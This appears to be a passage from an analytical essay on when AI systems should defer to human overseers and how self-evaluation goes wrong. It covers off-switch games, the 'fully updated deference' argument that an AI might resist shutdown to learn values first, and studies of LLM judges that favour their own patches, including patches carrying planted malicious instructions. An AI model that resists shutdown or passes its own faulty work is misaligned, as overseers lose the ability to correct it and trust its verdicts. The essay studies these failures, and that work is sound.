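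Their main example is an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

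If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code then contributes 3 − 1, new code contributes 5, and the average is 7/4. The human can also infer from the question that the code is new.

Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without loss, even if it doesn't know the full state. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, better information can lead the AI to defer either more or less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant should ask every time if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking.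 The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, while the human makes fewer of the decisions.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues showed that one extra message can turn an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. We can work out a smaller effect for the grid, where the system knows which plan it has, the operator knows the conditions, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

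| Conditions | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 10 | 5 | −2 |
| Cold spell | 10 | −2 | 5 |
| Line under repair | −1 | −4 | −4 |

If the only message the system can send is a request for approval, it should always ask. The operator will approve in normal demand and in a cold spell, which gives an average of 26/9, or 2.89. Running plan A immediately and asking about the others gives only 2.78.

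Now suppose the system can attach one of two labels to its request. If it always asks, two of the three plans have to share a label, and the best average is 3.11. If it runs plan A without asking, it can use one label for plan B and the other for plan C, which raises the average to 3.22, so the labels have made it worthwhile to bypass the operator. With three labels, the system can name every plan and return to always asking, for an average of 3.33.

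These examples are weak support for letting the grid system act alone, because they assume that its goals exactly match the operator's. Garber and colleagues pointed out that a payoff function may omit things people care about, and that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it may then do harm. They also assumed that asking carries no penalty and that the game has only one round. The same line of research includes cases in which an assistant gains by withholding information from a person who reasons badly. For designers, the more useful result is that the reason for bypassing a rational overseer disappears when the AI can report everything relevant it has seen and the overseer can rely on the report.

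### The objection from fully updated deference

The systems in these models defer because the human's decision gives them information. Once they can get that information elsewhere, they may have no reason to defer. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), this was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (formerly the Singularity Institute's) reply to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Russell helped develop the off-switch game.

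In Arbital's example, an AI assigns a probability of one third to each of three accounts of what is truly valuable. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers walk towards the off switch and concludes that the first account is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is right, while people would score 60 without the AI because they know which is right and act on it. The AI should then let them switch it off, even if knowing the right account would let it score 100.

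But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it is 90% sure which account is right, and then act on that one. If a wrong choice scores 0, this plan scores 90 on average, which is more than 60. An AI that foresees this will resist shutdown from the beginning, while it is still uncertain.

One possible remedy is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right account by watching people. The article argues that this undermines the AI's original reason to defer. The AI expected people to do well because their behaviour would fit the right account, and if it fits, the AI can learn from it. If people's behaviour fits both accounts equally well, the AI can probably find something that serves both even better. If no observation could settle which account is right, the AI will average over its remaining uncertainty and act as though it had one fixed goal.

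Defenders of the approach reply that an AI is right to stay on if it has learned what people value and correctly expects to serve those values better by staying on. They say resisting shutdown is harmful only if the AI has learned the wrong values, for instance because its designers left the true account of what people value off the list of possibilities it considers. Almost any approach to alignment, they add, would suffer from a mistake like that. This is a good point about where the fault lies, but people want an off switch mainly in case designers make such a mistake. An AI with the wrong list can study people for years and become more confident in the wrong answer.

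Another reply is that real systems will never finish updating, so they will keep some uncertainty and may have reason to defer throughout the period when people most need them to. That may well be true of systems with modest abilities. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that their result depends on the off switch being the AI's only source of information about its objective. An AI with other sources may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The objection is therefore right that uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference, though uncertainty may still help for a time.

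Arbital suggests that an AI would need to hold the stranger belief that its own reasoning will still reach the wrong answer after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people think it will. The article does not describe how to design an AI with such a belief.

### Deference that does not depend on the system's estimate

Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its models. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and does not want that priority to depend on Claude doubting its own judgment. Claude would therefore still have to accept correction even if it became sure it was right.

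Limited observation is part of the case for this. Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, and it may be unable to pause and consult a colleague. Some people give it false context to provoke harmful behaviour. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, the numbers set by training, so one mistaken judgment can recur in many conversations at once. Anthropic concludes that Claude should have a strong default towards conventional behaviour and be especially cautious when the stakes are high.

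Deference in this sense still allows Claude to object, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. In the off-switch game, this corresponds to letting the system switch itself off but forbidding it to act against the overseer's decision. If the grid system detects a danger that the engineers have missed, it may refuse to reroute the power, but it may not lock them out of the controls. Refusal can also do harm, for example when a hospital needs the power, so permission to decline does not remove every conflict.

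The earlier figures give a rough idea of the effect of such a rule. When the system's estimate of 0.95 is correct and the overseer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.05 less than acting. When a shared fault hides a true figure of 0.30, deferring is worth 0.60 more. With these numbers, the rule is better on average if the chance of such a fault is above about 8%. If a bad plan loses 10 instead of 1, the rule is better even when the estimate is correct, since deferring is worth about 0.81 and acting 0.45.

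Limited observation affects people too, and an AI may sometimes know that its overseers are making a mistake. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be right to think that resisting control would do good, that people with the same evidence might agree, and that its rule against resisting could have real downsides in such cases. It keeps the rule because people do not have the same evidence. If the grid system locked out the engineers to prevent a disaster, the engineers might see exactly what they would see if a fault had caused the lockout.

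## Hiding from the evaluator that it is judging itself

### Whether an AI can accept a prediction about itself

Blinding means hiding from the grid system that the file it has to judge, "candidate 7", contains its own code. The idea came up in 2008, when readers of a blog post by Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could ever accept a proof of its own good behaviour.

A commenter who signed as Unknown thought that nobody could prove that an AI more intelligent than people would do no harm, although it might be easy to show that harm was unlikely. Unknown reasoned that an AI that has yet to choose between two actions does not know which it will take. If someone shows it a proof that it will never take action A, it will reject the proof because it could still take A if it found a reason to. People could not follow such a proof either, because they are less intelligent than the AI.

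The argument assumes that an undecided AI cannot rule out any of its options, but an undecided person can know a great deal about the coming decision. Another commenter wrote that he could kill many people if he really wanted to, but was almost certain he never would. Similarly, the grid system may not know which of two power lines it will switch off tonight, but still be able to work out from its code that it will never switch off both.

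A commenter called Unknown replied that any particular action is possible for an intelligent being in some circumstances, and that an AI cannot foresee its circumstances. James Andrix, another commenter, answered that friendliness is not a particular action. He described an AI that is making paperclips when it reads its own code and finds that it would stop if continuing would harm a human. It goes on making paperclips until that danger arises, then stops, as it predicted. It could make this prediction without foreseeing the danger, because it only needed to know how it would respond.

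Unknown had a better argument, about a program that does Y if told it will do X, and X if told it will do Y. The program is deterministic, yet no prediction announced to it can be right. A prediction written on paper and kept in a drawer can be right, even if a child wrote it. This undermines Unknown's inference that people cannot know what the AI cannot know, because the prediction fails when the program hears it, however intelligent the predictor is. Andrix also asked why an AI would have this contrary habit. If it did, people could stop the paperclip maker by telling it that they expected it to continue.

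Andrix proposed that an AI could examine a piece of code, conclude that the code would reliably be friendly, and only then discover that the code was its own. He compared it to an oncologist who looks at a scan of his own head and sees a fatal tumour. The scan's result does not depend on whose head it is. Andrix did not think this order was necessary, but he thought it would stop people from expecting the AI to resist the verdict as a human might.

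His proposal assumes that the file contains everything that determines the system's conduct, including its stored memory. It also assumes that the system will behave the same way after it receives the verdict. A grid system that relaxes its safety margins after receiving a verdict that it is safe would violate this second assumption. To catch that, the engineers would have to ask how candidate 7 would behave after it is shown a favourable verdict on itself.

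Yudkowsky replied to Unknown that proving to an AI that it will not do X amounts to the AI deciding against X. A convincing proof would have to show the AI that X is a terrible idea, so by the time the AI was convinced, it would also have decided against X. If it might still do X in some circumstances, there was no valid proof. He set aside some worries about the limits of formal proof.

This is right for a system that acts on reasons, when the proof works through those reasons. A proof can also work through a mechanism, such as a fuse that makes X impossible whatever the system decides. Also, a verdict that is partly a decision is no longer purely a prediction. A grid system that believes "I will never cut off a hospital" may stop considering that option because of the belief, which makes the belief true, but a belief that it will cut off hospitals could come true in the same way. As long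 as the system thinks candidate 7 is another system, its verdict can only be a prediction, which is what the engineers asked for.

### What blinding can and cannot remove

Learning a fact never makes an ideal reasoner do worse on average, provided that learning it uses no resources. Hiding from an evaluator that it is judging itself therefore makes sense only if the evaluator would misuse that fact. The most likely misuse is partiality, meaning that the evaluator is more lenient because the work is its own.

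In the earlier example, an unsafe system with an independent fault answered "yes" with probability 0.3, and a "yes" raised the probability of safety from 0.7 to 0.88. Suppose those figures are for blinded systems, and a system that knows it is judging itself changes a third of its "no" answers to "yes". Without blinding, the unsafe system then answers "yes" with probability 0.53, and a "yes" raises the probability of safety only to 0.81, compared with 0.88 with blinding.

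Blinding the evaluator helps very little if the fault is shared. A grid system that disregards hospitals will pass candidate 7 with probability 0.9 even when blinded, and partiality would raise this only to 0.93. In both cases, the probability that the candidate is safe after a "yes" is 0.71.

A system that would lie about itself to keep running does not have that reason to lie about another system. If it can detect faults as well as the system with an independent fault, hiding that it is judging itself lowers its chance of answering "yes" from 1 to 0.3. But if it recognises its own code half the time, the chance is 0.65, and a "yes" raises the probability of safety to only 0.77. Even when unsure, it could also approve any system that might be itself.

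Blinding also has a drawback. The grid system may have stored information about repairs that failed without leaving a trace in the log, but nothing in a question about candidate 7 would prompt it to use that information. The engineers could add it to the file, but each addition would make the file easier to recognise.

### The same action in a fresh context

Coding models already review their own work. A model may write a patch (a change to a program) and then advise a developer whether to accept it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this arrangement affects the judgment of ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by comparing their ratings of the same actions presented in different ways. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation without implying that the model had produced it. In the "previous turn" format, the action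 appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it within one reply.

One experiment used real software problems with automatic tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the judge's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen working patch a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

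| Where the model met its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Its own previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| The same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The scores separated working patches from faulty ones less well, mainly because the faulty patches' scores rose more. The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while a chart caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code. The figures are best read as one clear example.

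A shared fault cannot explain the drop, because the judge could detect that the patches were faulty when they were presented in a new conversation. It failed to use that ability when the patch appeared to be its own, and blinding can remove this kind of error.

In a security test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like instructions from the maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as building database queries in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it. Suppose a judge approves 95% of safe patches, and the share of unsafe patches it approves rises from 10% to 50%. The likelihood ratio of an approval drops from 9.5 to 1.9. If 70% of patches are safe, the probability that an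 approved patch is safe falls from 0.96 to 0.82.

In a simulation where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same disclosure appeared to be its own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated code for harmfulness, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because longer reasoning put more distance between the model and its earlier work.

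### Why fixed examples overrate a self-judge

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples, since they can label them once and reuse them for every model. To test self-review, they can insert each example into the conversation as if the judge had written it. Khullar and colleagues found that this method can entirely miss a judge's bias toward its own work. When the patches came from another model, AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that implied self-authorship, the same as in a new conversation. The bias was strongest when the judge had actually written the patch.

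A developer who relies on the fixed examples may therefore set the wrong threshold. Suppose the developer accepts any patch that scores above 6, and faulty patches in the collection score 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2% of faulty patches will get through. If the judge rates its own faulty patches 2 points higher, about 25% of them will get through, and the developer could not have learned this from the original test.

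The contrast also helps to explain the bias, because if the "previous turn" format only raised scores in general, it would raise the scores models give to other models' patches as much as those they give to their own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model somehow recognises its own answer, or that producing an answer commits it to a favourable view of that answer, but they do not establish the mechanism.

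The pattern was not universal. In a set of 200 fixed scenarios about phishing emails and similar hazards, some models underrated the risk of actions they had not actually produced. On fixed essays about ethical questions, seven of the ten models became harsher on average when the essay appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 became 2.42 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became 0.74 points more lenient. The experiments also used short, simple conversations, so it is unclear how large the effect would be after hours of work on a real project. A developer can still use the remedy in the meantime, since it takes little effort to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there.

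### Telling the judge who the author is

Starting a new conversation removes the appearance that the judge wrote the work, but a developer could also state who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues showed judges identical insecure patches with a note that the judge had written them, a note that another model had, or no note. Each model's average scores usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, far less than they shifted with the patch's position in the conversation. Similarly, a label moved scores by less than 0.2 points in Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview.

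Labels can matter more when the task is a matter of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rate one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognise a selection by its wording. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally without labels, then labelled each "your own selection" or "another language model". A selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the "own" label, whoever had made it. The true author made no significant difference to the score.

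Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the scores for feasibility.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because stated authorship has a modest effect in both papers. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues' more notable result is that implied authorship can have a much larger effect.

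When a label names a particular company's model, reputation can also affect the judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the text, and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. False labels could reverse a ranking and shift preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites studies in which human readers also found identical articles less trustworthy when a label attributed them to a machine. The models in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) mostly showed the same bias against machine authors, but the shifts were below 1%.

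Engineers can hide from the judge which model it is, as well as who wrote the text. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI models. In its public chat interface, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and Gemini's with the unpleasant ones in 98% of cases. Through the programming interface, where it had no instructions identifying which model it was, the figure was 53%, which did not differ significantly from chance. The preference returned when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT, and switched to Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

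The assigned identity also affected a judgment about safety. GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot from a written description that named the model behind it. When told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-based version a score of 4.77 out of 7 and the Gemini-based version 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT-based version 4.57 and the Gemini-based version 5.12. Across tests of this kind, asking for neutrality reduced the share of judgments that favoured the option linked to the assigned identity only from 65.6% to 64.9%.

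Leaving out the model's name may therefore work better than asking the model to ignore it. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still matched words such as "me" with pleasant words when they had no assigned identity, so the self-preference remained even though it wasn't tied to a particular model. These are also older models, and a newer one may identify itself without being given its name.

### A liking for its own style

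Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own work over someone else's, even when neither is labelled with its author. For example, a judge that likes and writes short sentences may prefer its own essay without knowing who wrote it. This differs from self-attribution bias, where the work stays the same and only its apparent author changes.

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that some language models could tell their own texts from those of other models and people, and that the models better at this also favoured their own texts more. Later evidence on recognition is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition when they used different prompts, because models picked the answer they judged best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models did poorly when asked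 whether they had written a given text, and they rarely answered "yes". *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes other work in which researchers found a pattern inside a small Llama model that they could adjust to make the model claim or disclaim a text. Recognition seems to depend on the model and on how the question is asked.

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this with problems that have verifiable answers. Stronger models did prefer themselves more, and much of that preference was deserved. But judges also favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they had solved badly.

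Even that result may exaggerate the partiality. A judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks both wrong answers equally often, partiality is not the cause. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

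When rerun on the news summaries that Panickssery and his co-authors had used, the test showed no remaining self-preference. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 17.8 percentage points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Some bias remained elsewhere, such as on a test of general knowledge, where Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 23 points more support than it gave other models' wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict had reduced harmful self-preference in the earlier work, but here it helped some models and made others worse.

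After the correction, many judges no longer appear to favour their own answers. But most of the support for wrong answers came from judges that could not recognise a wrong answer, whoever had written it. Hiding the author does not fix this, which should worry anyone who hopes to repair self-assessment by blinding.

Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test suggests the same. Seven of the ten models rated their own story selections above the others' on average. The difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The judges did not favour their own selections, even though a simple statistical program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

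Where models do recognise their own prose, a developer can try to disguise it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer questions about long passages and then choose between their own answer and a rival's. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own or to prefer it. One judge, Mistral-Small, chose the right answer in 34% of these cases, up from 27%. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

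Mahbub and Feng expected a more thorough disguise to work better, so they had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer until both answers were in the judge's own style. Instead, recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Without a difference in style, the judge chose the answer whose content it agreed with, which was its own. Mahbub and Feng concluded that self-preference could not be eliminated completely without separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. Engineers could likewise rewrite candidate 7's code until the grid system could not recognise it, but the grid system would still agree with the code's decision to put the factory before the hospital.

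## Whether more information helps an evaluator that reasons badly

Blinding an evaluator gives it less information, but engineers who distrust a verdict would usually give the evaluator more. If the grid system has judged itself safe based on one month of logs, they might give it a year of logs and ask again. An ideal reasoner could only gain from this on average, but an evaluator that reasons badly may become more certain of the same mistake.

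### Why free information never hurts an ideal evaluator

I. J. Good proved the general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), showing that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected payoff. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits Leonard Savage with an earlier proof in 1954 and describes a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

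Suppose the evaluator can connect the grid system or keep it off, and can first run a free test. Write P(e) for the probability of test result e, and U(a|e) for the expected payoff of act a once the evaluator knows the result. Then

value of choosing now = max over a of Σ P(e) U(a|e)

value of testing first = Σ P(e) × (max over a of U(a|e))

An evaluator that chooses now must pick a single act without knowing the test result. Call its best choice a*. After the test, a* is still available, so for any result e, the best act is worth at least U(a*|e). Averaged over all results, testing first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing a* now.

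In the earlier example, the system is safe with probability 0.7, running a safe system gains 1, and running an unsafe one loses 5. Running it without a test has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the evaluator keeps it off and gets 0. With a test that passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, the evaluator can run the system only after a pass, which raises the expected value to 0.665 − 0.15, or about 0.52. If the test instead passes 95% of safe systems and half of unsafe ones, running the system after a pass would yield 0.665 − 0.75, which is below zero. The evaluator then keeps the system off whatever the result and still gets 0, so the poorer test neither helps nor harms it.

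David Blackwell gave "more information" an exact meaning in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as a second if someone who sees the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random errors, without knowing the true state. For example, an engineer can write the summary from the full log but can't rebuild the log from the summary. Blackwell proved that the first signal is at least as informative as the second exactly when every ideal decision-maker, whatever its prior beliefs and payoffs, expects to do at least as well with the first.

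Many pairs of signals have no fixed ranking. Imagine a strict test that fails every unsafe system but also half of the safe ones, and a lenient test that passes every safe system but also half of the unsafe ones. Adding error to either test's results can't reproduce the other's. If an unsafe system does harm of 2, the strict test is worth 0.35 and the lenient one 0.40. If the harm is 5, the strict test is still worth 0.35, but the lenient one is worth nothing. Likewise, it may be impossible to say whether a code audit is more informative than a year of logs without specifying the stakes.

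### What the theorem takes for granted

The test must not change the options the evaluator is choosing between. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it can't be used when it is needed.

Knowledge can also make an option worse even if nobody changes the option itself. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first look up the villain. The reader does better not to look, because the novel would then lose its suspense.

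In another of his cases, a reliable predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window. If she expects it, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. A chooser who thinks the two predictions equally likely, and does not look, takes the white box and expects $1. A chooser who looks would become convinced that she had predicted it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by the chooser's estimate before looking. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. Engineers could face a similar problem if a supplier prepared the grid system differently depending on whether it expected an inspection.

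The other premises require the evaluator to update by Bayes' rule, to then choose the act with the highest expected payoff, and to know in advance that it will do both. Skyrms gives two examples of failure. In one, a prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. In the other, a compulsive loser reasons perfectly and then picks the worst act.

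Good's proof uses the evaluator's own probabilities, so it shows only that the evaluator will expect to gain from more information. An outsider can expect the same only if those probabilities are sound. At a minimum, they must give the truth a probability above zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Skyrms also showed that the theorem holds even if nobody can put into words what the evaluator is about to learn, as long as the evaluator trusts the probability it will end up with. For example, supposing that it will become 96% sure of something, it must now consider that thing 96% likely. Its present probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards. An evaluator that is 70% sure the grid system is safe can expect the better of the two tests above to raise this to 96% or lower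 it to 11%, and these average 70% when weighted by the chances of a pass and a fail. If an evaluator can foresee that its confidence will rise whatever happens, either it should already be more confident or it is about to make a mistake.

### Misreading the evidence

In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled confirmatory bias, the tendency to misread evidence as support for what one already believes, drawing on several psychological experiments.

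One of these, by Plous, concerned a judgment about safety. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same material about the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. Afterwards, 54% of supporters were more in favour and 7% less, while 45% of opponents were more opposed and 7% less. This doesn't quite prove the bias, because the two groups may already have differed in how they read ambiguous evidence.

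Darley and Gross avoided that problem by giving similar groups of students different first impressions. Students who had seen a nine-year-old girl in a well-off neighbourhood rated her reading level 0.39 of a school grade higher than students who had seen her in a poor one. Other students saw her in one of the two neighbourhoods and also watched the same video of her answering questions, and their ratings differed by 0.96 of a grade.

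One problem is double counting. An evaluator with good grounds for thinking the grid system is safe may reasonably read an ambiguous log entry as harmless. But it makes a mistake if it then counts that reading as further evidence that the system is safe.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, the evaluator considers two hypotheses and receives independent signals, each pointing to the true one with probability θ. When it leans towards one hypothesis, it misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q. It reads supporting signals correctly, does not know that it misreads any, and otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly.

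Suppose the grid system is unsafe, signals are right 60% of the time, and an evaluator that leans towards "safe" misreads half of the contrary ones. Then 40% of the signals really do point to "safe". Another 60% point to "unsafe", and the evaluator misreads half of them, so it perceives support for its mistake 70% of the time:

(1 − θ) + qθ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The evaluator multiplies its odds on "safe" by θ/(1 − θ) = 1.5 for each signal it counts for "safe", and divides them by 1.5 for each signal it counts for "unsafe". Out of 25 signals, it will on average count 17.5 for "safe" and 7.5 for "unsafe". In a typical case, the surplus of 10 multiplies its odds on "safe", the wrong answer, by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An evaluator that began 60% sure of "safe" would end about 99% sure. An accurate reader of the same signals would have counted 10 for "safe" and 15 for "unsafe", and divided its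 odds on "safe" by about 7.6.

A mild bias does much less damage. If q is less than 1 − 1/(2θ), the evaluator perceives less than 50% support for its mistake, and with more data it slowly returns to the truth. When signals are right 60% of the time, this threshold is one in six. At that accuracy, an evaluator that misreads one contrary signal in ten perceives 46% support for its mistake and recovers at 40% of the speed of an accurate reader.

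Above the threshold, even unlimited signals may not help. The table shows how often an evaluator that starts undecided becomes permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis.

| Signals that are right | Misreads a quarter of contrary signals | Misreads half of contrary signals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 34% |
| 75% | 0% | 13% |
| 90% | 0% | 2% |

An evaluator that starts out 60% sure of the mistake does much worse. If signals are right 60% of the time and it misreads half of the contrary ones, it stays wrong permanently in 72% of cases. Rabin and Schrag proved that when signals are weak enough, any misreading makes it nearly certain that an initial mistake will last. They calculated that if signals are right 55.1% of the time and the evaluator misreads a third of the contrary ones, an evaluator that starts out 60% sure of the mistake stays wrong permanently in 79% of cases. For simplicity,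 their model keeps the misreading rate the same however strong the belief is. They thought it more realistic for the rate to rise as the belief strengthens, but did not expect that to change the main results.

An observer who knows about the bias can learn more from the evaluator's report than the evaluator can. Rabin and Schrag give an extreme example in which signals are right 75% of the time and the evaluator misreads 95% of the contrary ones. The evaluator counts four signals for its favourite hypothesis and three against, and puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. An observer who knows these counts and the misreading rate puts the odds at only 0.63 to 1. The evaluator recorded the three contrary signals despite a strong bias, so they are probably real, while most of the favourable ones would have looked favourable in any case. Such mixed records are rare when the bias is this strong, and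 an evaluator in the model is still right more often than wrong about which hypothesis is more likely.

The engineers can apply this reasoning to the milder case. While the evaluator leans towards "safe", it counts a signal as favourable with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.7 if it is unsafe. A favourable count therefore multiplies the odds by 1.14 instead of 1.5. The evaluator counts a signal as unfavourable with probability 0.2 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, so an unfavourable count still divides the odds by 1.5. If the evaluator has leaned towards "safe" throughout, the record that multiplied the evaluator's odds by 58 should cut the engineers' odds roughly in half.

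### Evidence that can only agree

In Rabin and Schrag's model, the signals are fair, but the evaluator can misread them. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das considers inquiries that raise a person's confidence in a claim whatever the result.

In his first example, somebody is 99% sure that a wall is red and gives a 1% chance to its being white under red light. It will look red either way. Some philosophers hold that a person who looks at a red wall gains the evidence that it is red, not merely that it looks red. If the person also gains "the wall is red" as evidence when the wall is white, confidence rises to 100% in both cases. Suppose the person can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a certain payment of 0.995. Before looking, the person values the bet at 0.99 and prefers the certain payment. After looking, the person will take the bet. By the person's own estimate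 beforehand, a free look therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.005.

In Das's second example, all the evidence is true. There is a 99% chance that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood, a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If the wall is both red and sandalwood, the person learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white under red light, the person learns only that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume and raises their confidence that it is both to about 99.5%. If it is perfumed ordinary wood, they learn only that it is red, which has the same effect. Because confidence rises in every case, looking would lead the person to turn down a certain payment of 0.9925 for a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both, though their prior estimate values that bet at only 0.99.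 Das proved that whenever a way of updating is sure to raise confidence in some claim, there is a decision for which free evidence does harm by the person's own prior estimate.

The person can avoid this problem by counting as evidence only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. The person expected both observations, so neither changes their beliefs. Engineers can follow the same rule when they design records. Suppose the grid system's self-test prints "normal" both when the circuit breakers work and when the self-test itself has broken down. The evaluator should then record "the self-test printed normal". If it records "the breakers work" instead, it will become more confident every night that they work, whether or not they do.

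### Learning the wrong lesson from each result

An evaluator can read every signal correctly and still learn something false if its model rules out the truth. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack (2018) studied an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is. Its results depend on its actual ability, an outside condition it doesn't know, and how well its action suits that condition. The results fall short of what it expects, and since it never doubts its ability, it blames the condition and changes its action to suit its new belief.

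A version for the grid shows how this goes wrong. Let the system's average daily score be

score = skill + condition − 0.24 × (setting − condition)²

where "condition" is the state of the power lines and "setting" is how hard the system drives them. The best setting equals the condition. Suppose the system overrates its skill by 1 point but begins with a correct estimate of the lines, and therefore with the best setting. Its scores average 1 point less than it expects. It blames about 0.83 points of the shortfall on lines that are worse than it thought, and the other 0.17 on a setting that would be too high for such lines, so it drives them less hard.

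The wrong setting now lowers the score by about 0.17. When the system estimates the lines again from its new scores, it places them about 1.14 points below their true condition and changes the setting again, which lowers the score further. The process ends with an estimate 1.67 points too low and a setting that loses 0.67 points a day, whereas the system would have lost nothing if it had never been able to change its setting. The scores then match its expectations, so it has no reason to reconsider. A longer record would average out the daily variation and make the system more confident in the wrong estimate.

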